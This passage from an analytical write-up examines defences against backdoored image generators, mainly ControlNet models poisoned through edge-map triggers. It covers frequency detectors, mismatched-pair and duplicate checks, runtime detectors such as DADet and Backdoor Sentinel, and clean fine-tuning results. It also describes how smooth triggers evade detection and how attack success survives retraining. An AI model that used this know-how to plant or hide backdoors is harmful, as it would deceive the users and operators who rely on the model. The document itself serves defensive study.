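The cosine swings between −1 and 1, but its typical size doesn't fall as $k$ rises, so a clean line drawing contains strong high frequencies. A detector trained on photographs would therefore probably reject nearly every edge map. Retraining it on edge maps wouldn't solve the problem, because the outline of a logo and the outline of a chair have similar frequencies. Pose maps have the same problem. A detector trained on depth maps might work better, since a sharp mark on a smooth surface would stand out, but nobody appears to have tested one.

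Attackers can also avoid high frequencies. Zeng and colleagues designed a smooth trigger that activated a classifier's backdoor 97.25% of the time. After they retrained the detector on this trigger, it classified 82.5% of the images correctly and caught 89% of other smooth triggers on average. Retraining on simpler smoothed patterns didn't help with triggers the detector hadn't seen. A natural next test would be a watermark like VINE's, which favours low frequencies.

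### Mismatched pairs and repeated targets

Someone who trains a ControlNet can also check the training data. A curator might notice that the maps and pictures in Lapid and Dubin's poisoned pairs don't match. A program can also find the mismatch, whatever the trigger looks like, by computing a new edge map from each picture and comparing it with the one supplied.

Let $E$ be the line pixels in the supplied map, and let $E'$ be the pixels on or next to a line in the new map. The share of supplied lines that match is

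$$A=\frac{|E\cap E'|}{|E|}$$

For an honest pair with the same detector settings, $A$ is close to 1. If the two pictures are unrelated and lines cover 5% of the new map, $E'$ covers about 15%, because widening a one-pixel line by a pixel on each side triples its area. About 15% of the supplied lines would then match by chance. This gap is large enough that the check should work even if the trigger is a single faint dot.

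The settings may differ, especially if the dataset's creators used random Canny thresholds. The program can allow for this by using low thresholds, so that the new map contains the lines of any stricter map. It would also have to tolerate resizing and compression. The same idea works for depth maps and poses, comparing relative distances or joint positions instead of lines.

Discarding the supplied maps and training on the recomputed ones is even simpler. The explicit picture would then have its own edge map, without the logo, so the model would not learn to connect the logo with the picture. Lapid and Dubin's attack on training data therefore depends on a victim who trusts maps made by someone else.

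A target that changes only part of the picture is harder to catch. In the pixel art experiment by Pan and colleagues, where the target is a small added bee, nearly all the lines in the map would still match the picture. A program would have to look for edges in the picture that are missing from the map, and examine small areas separately. In their experiment with cats, a dog in the same position as the cat it replaced could have almost the same depth map. A classifier that compared the picture with its caption would be more useful in that case, since "kitty" doesn't describe a dog.

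Repeated target images are another clue, since all of Lapid and Dubin's poisoned pairs share one picture. A program can find identical files by comparing short digital fingerprints, and other kinds of fingerprint also match resized or compressed copies. Web collections contain many innocent duplicates, but these have the same edge map each time, so one picture paired with ten unrelated edge maps is strong evidence of poisoning.

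This check also suits poisoned editing data, which has no map to recompute. About 1,000 of Chen and colleagues' training examples share one "after" picture, and the invisible watermark doesn't hide this repetition. An attacker could use a different target picture in each example, but varied targets are harder for a model to learn, and Lapid and Dubin didn't test whether ten examples are enough to teach them.

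Screening the pictures for explicit content would find Lapid and Dubin's target without comparing maps, but it would miss a hat or a bee.

Lapid and Dubin list evading common data-cleaning procedures as one of the attacker's goals, but they don't test any of these procedures in their July paper. They recommend checking the source and content of conditioning maps, and the mismatch in their data suggests that even a basic check would catch this version of the attack.

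None of these checks helps someone who downloads a finished ControlNet, because the download doesn't include the training pairs.

### Detectors for noise, text and conditioning images

A person with a finished model can still examine what happens when it generates a picture. Researchers have built several detectors for this, mostly for triggers in the starting noise or the prompt. *DADet* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) and *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describe earlier detectors alongside their own. One of the earlier detectors is NaviT2I, from *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (Zhai, 2025).

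| Detector | What it measures | Designed for triggers in |
|---|---|---|
| DisDet | Statistics of the starting noise | Starting noise |
| T2IShield | Links between words and parts of the picture | Prompts |
| NaviT2I | Changes in neuron activity early in generation | Prompts |
| Backdoor Sentinel | Jumps in the predicted noise between steps | Prompts |
| DADet | Early estimates of the finished picture | Conditioning images |

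DisDet can't detect a trigger in a control map, because the attacker leaves the starting noise unchanged. T2IShield and NaviT2I look for the effects of suspicious words, but Lapid and Dubin's backdoor doesn't need such words.

Backdoor Sentinel is easier to adapt. At each step $t$, Wang and colleagues compare the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon_t$ with the next prediction:

$$\text{TNC}_t=\text{MSE}(\hat\epsilon_t,\hat\epsilon_{t-1})$$

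They found this difference stays stable for clean prompts but jumps at certain steps for triggered ones. The detector compares the values with a baseline from 500 clean examples. It needs the model's noise predictions but not its weights, and a ControlNet also produces noise predictions.

A control map trigger with a fixed target might not cause a jump, though. Suppose that the backdoor works perfectly, so that every estimate of the finished picture is the target $y$. Under a common sampling method that adds no fresh noise, the next noisy picture is

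$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,y+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat\epsilon_t$$

The correct noise prediction for that picture is $\hat\epsilon_t$ again, so the difference is zero. A detector for this backdoor would have to flag unusually low values as well as unusually high ones. Real backdoors are less exact, and only an experiment could show which effect is stronger.

DADet is the only detector in the table with results for triggers in conditioning images. Yu and colleagues start generation from several different noise patterns and stop after two steps. At that point, each run $i$ gives a blurry estimate $P_i$ of the finished picture. The detector multiplies the distance between these estimates and the conditioning image $c$ by the similarity of the estimates to one another:

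$$\text{DAV}=\left(\frac1n\sum_i\lVert P_i-c\rVert^2\right)\left(\sum_{i<j}\frac{P_i\cdot P_j}{\lVert P_i\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of values in each picture. A clean photograph produces estimates that resemble it but differ from one another. With a trigger, all the runs converge on the same target, which looks nothing like the photograph, so both factors rise. Yu and colleagues set the threshold using 500 clean samples, without knowing the trigger.

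The detector was tested on everyday photographs with missing areas for the model to fill. With the faint, learned triggers of Li and colleagues, it caught 99% of the triggered photographs, and 97–99% of the photographs it flagged did contain a trigger. When the trigger was a grey box or a stop sign in the corner, both figures were 99–100%.

The share of correct alarms would be far lower in ordinary use than in the tests. If the tests used equal numbers of clean and triggered photographs, a precision of 97% implies a false alarm rate of about 3%. A service that received one triggered photograph in 10,000 would then get about 300 false alarms for each real one. It could still apply a harmless remedy, such as rotating the flagged photographs, but investigating every alarm would be impractical.

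DADet should suit InstructPix2Pix, whose clean outputs resemble the input photograph, although Yu and colleagues didn't test it on watermark triggers. It doesn't transfer directly to ControlNet. A normal picture looks nothing like the black-and-white edge map used to generate it, so the distance factor would be large with or without a trigger. The similarity factor might be enough by itself, since it caught 99–100% of the triggers in the starting noise when Yu and colleagues used it alone on models without a conditioning image. But a control map fixes much of the layout, so even clean estimates would resemble one another more than usual.

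An operator without access to intermediate steps could generate several finished pictures from the same map and compare them. UFID, a detector by Guan, Hu and colleagues, works on this principle. It uses only the inputs and outputs, and checks how consistent the outputs remain after random changes to the input. Ten nearly identical explicit pictures from one edge map would be strong evidence of a backdoor. The method is weaker when the target is a kind of content, such as dogs, rather than one fixed picture, because the outputs can differ from one another. It also multiplies the computation needed for every request.

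For explicit targets, filtering the outputs is simpler. A service that ran Lapid and Dubin's explicit-content detector on its outputs, with their threshold, would block every attack they counted as successful. It would also block some innocent pictures, but the published figures don't show how many.

These methods examine one input at a time and can reveal a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. According to Papernotes, Lapid and Dubin also recommend, in their revision, verifying digital signatures and probing models automatically. A signature confirms who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the publisher is honest. Probes without the trigger will find a backdoor only if its EAR is high enough for the target to appear by accident.

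### Fine-tuning on clean data

A user who suspects that a ControlNet has a backdoor can try to remove it by training the ControlNet further on trusted data. Lapid and Dubin reportedly tested this in the revision of their paper. They again froze the base model, and they lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, to a tenth of the value they had used to implant the backdoor.

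| Photographs | ASR before | ASR after | 95% interval after, for 100 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | 96% | 25% | 18–34% |
| ImageNet | 100% | 93% | 86–97% |

The results come from Papernotes, since the July version of the paper doesn't include this experiment. The starting rates match those of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 models with a 5% poison rate, so Lapid and Dubin probably treated those models. The difference between the two collections is far too large to come from the choice of test images.

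Papernotes attributes it to the variety of the photographs. Portraits resemble one another, so they push the network's weights in a consistent direction and overwrite the backdoor, while ImageNet's animals, vehicles and household objects push the weights in many directions and the changes partly cancel out. This is plausible, but the experiment changed both the backdoored model and the trusted data, so it can't separate their effects. A better test would fine-tune the ImageNet model on portraits and the portrait model on ImageNet. If the variety of the trusted data is what matters, portraits should weaken both backdoors.

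The backdoors themselves may have differed. ImageNet's edge maps are cluttered, so a network trained on them has to distinguish the logo from lettering, leaves and furniture. It may have learned to respond only to the logo's exact outline. Clean maps would then hardly activate the part of the network that detects the logo, so fine-tuning would leave that part unchanged. Portraits often have little in the lower right corner, so a cruder rule, such as responding to many lines there, may have been enough. A clean portrait with a patterned collar would partly activate such a rule, and fine-tuning would weaken it.

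Fine-tuning may also have changed one model much more than the other. If a ControlNet already performs well on clean data, its errors are small, so its weight updates are small too. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2025) observed that ordinary fine-tuning of image classifiers often gets stuck where the loss is low for both clean and poisoned examples, so further training does little to remove the backdoor. Lapid and Dubin could check for a difference between their models by measuring how far each one's weights moved. A higher learning rate might move the ImageNet model away from the backdoor, at some risk to its normal abilities.

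It is less likely that the ImageNet backdoor simply had more margin above the similarity threshold of 0.7. In the July results for the matching models, triggered outputs had an average CLIP similarity of 0.88 for ImageNet and 0.87 for portraits.

The fall to 25% may also overstate how much fine-tuning helps on portraits, because it could have distorted the target enough to fail the similarity test without making it harmless. Even if the true rate is 25%, an attacker who tries three times would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once, provided the starting noise alone determines the outcome.

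The type of trigger matters in other models. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, 2026) tested ways of cleaning poisoned CLIP models and found that older methods worked less well on new, structured triggers than on familiar ones. In one comparison, the older method CleanCLIP reduced the ASR from 95.6% to 42.4%, while Singh's own method reduced it to 18.1%. Lapid and Dubin presumably used the same logo for both collections, so the type of trigger can't explain the gap between them, but a result for one logo may not hold for a silhouette or a watermark.

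Wang and colleagues' repair method for text triggers retrains the model only at the denoising steps where their detector found a jump. It disabled 98.5% of triggered samples on average. But it starts from a prompt that the detector has flagged, so a ControlNet version would first need a triggered map.

The ImageNet result is the more relevant one for most users. A general-purpose edge ControlNet has to handle rooms, animals and street scenes, so its owner would fine-tune it on varied pictures. The owner couldn't measure the ASR afterwards without knowing the trigger, and the clean outputs would look normal whether the backdoor was gone or still worked 93% of the time.
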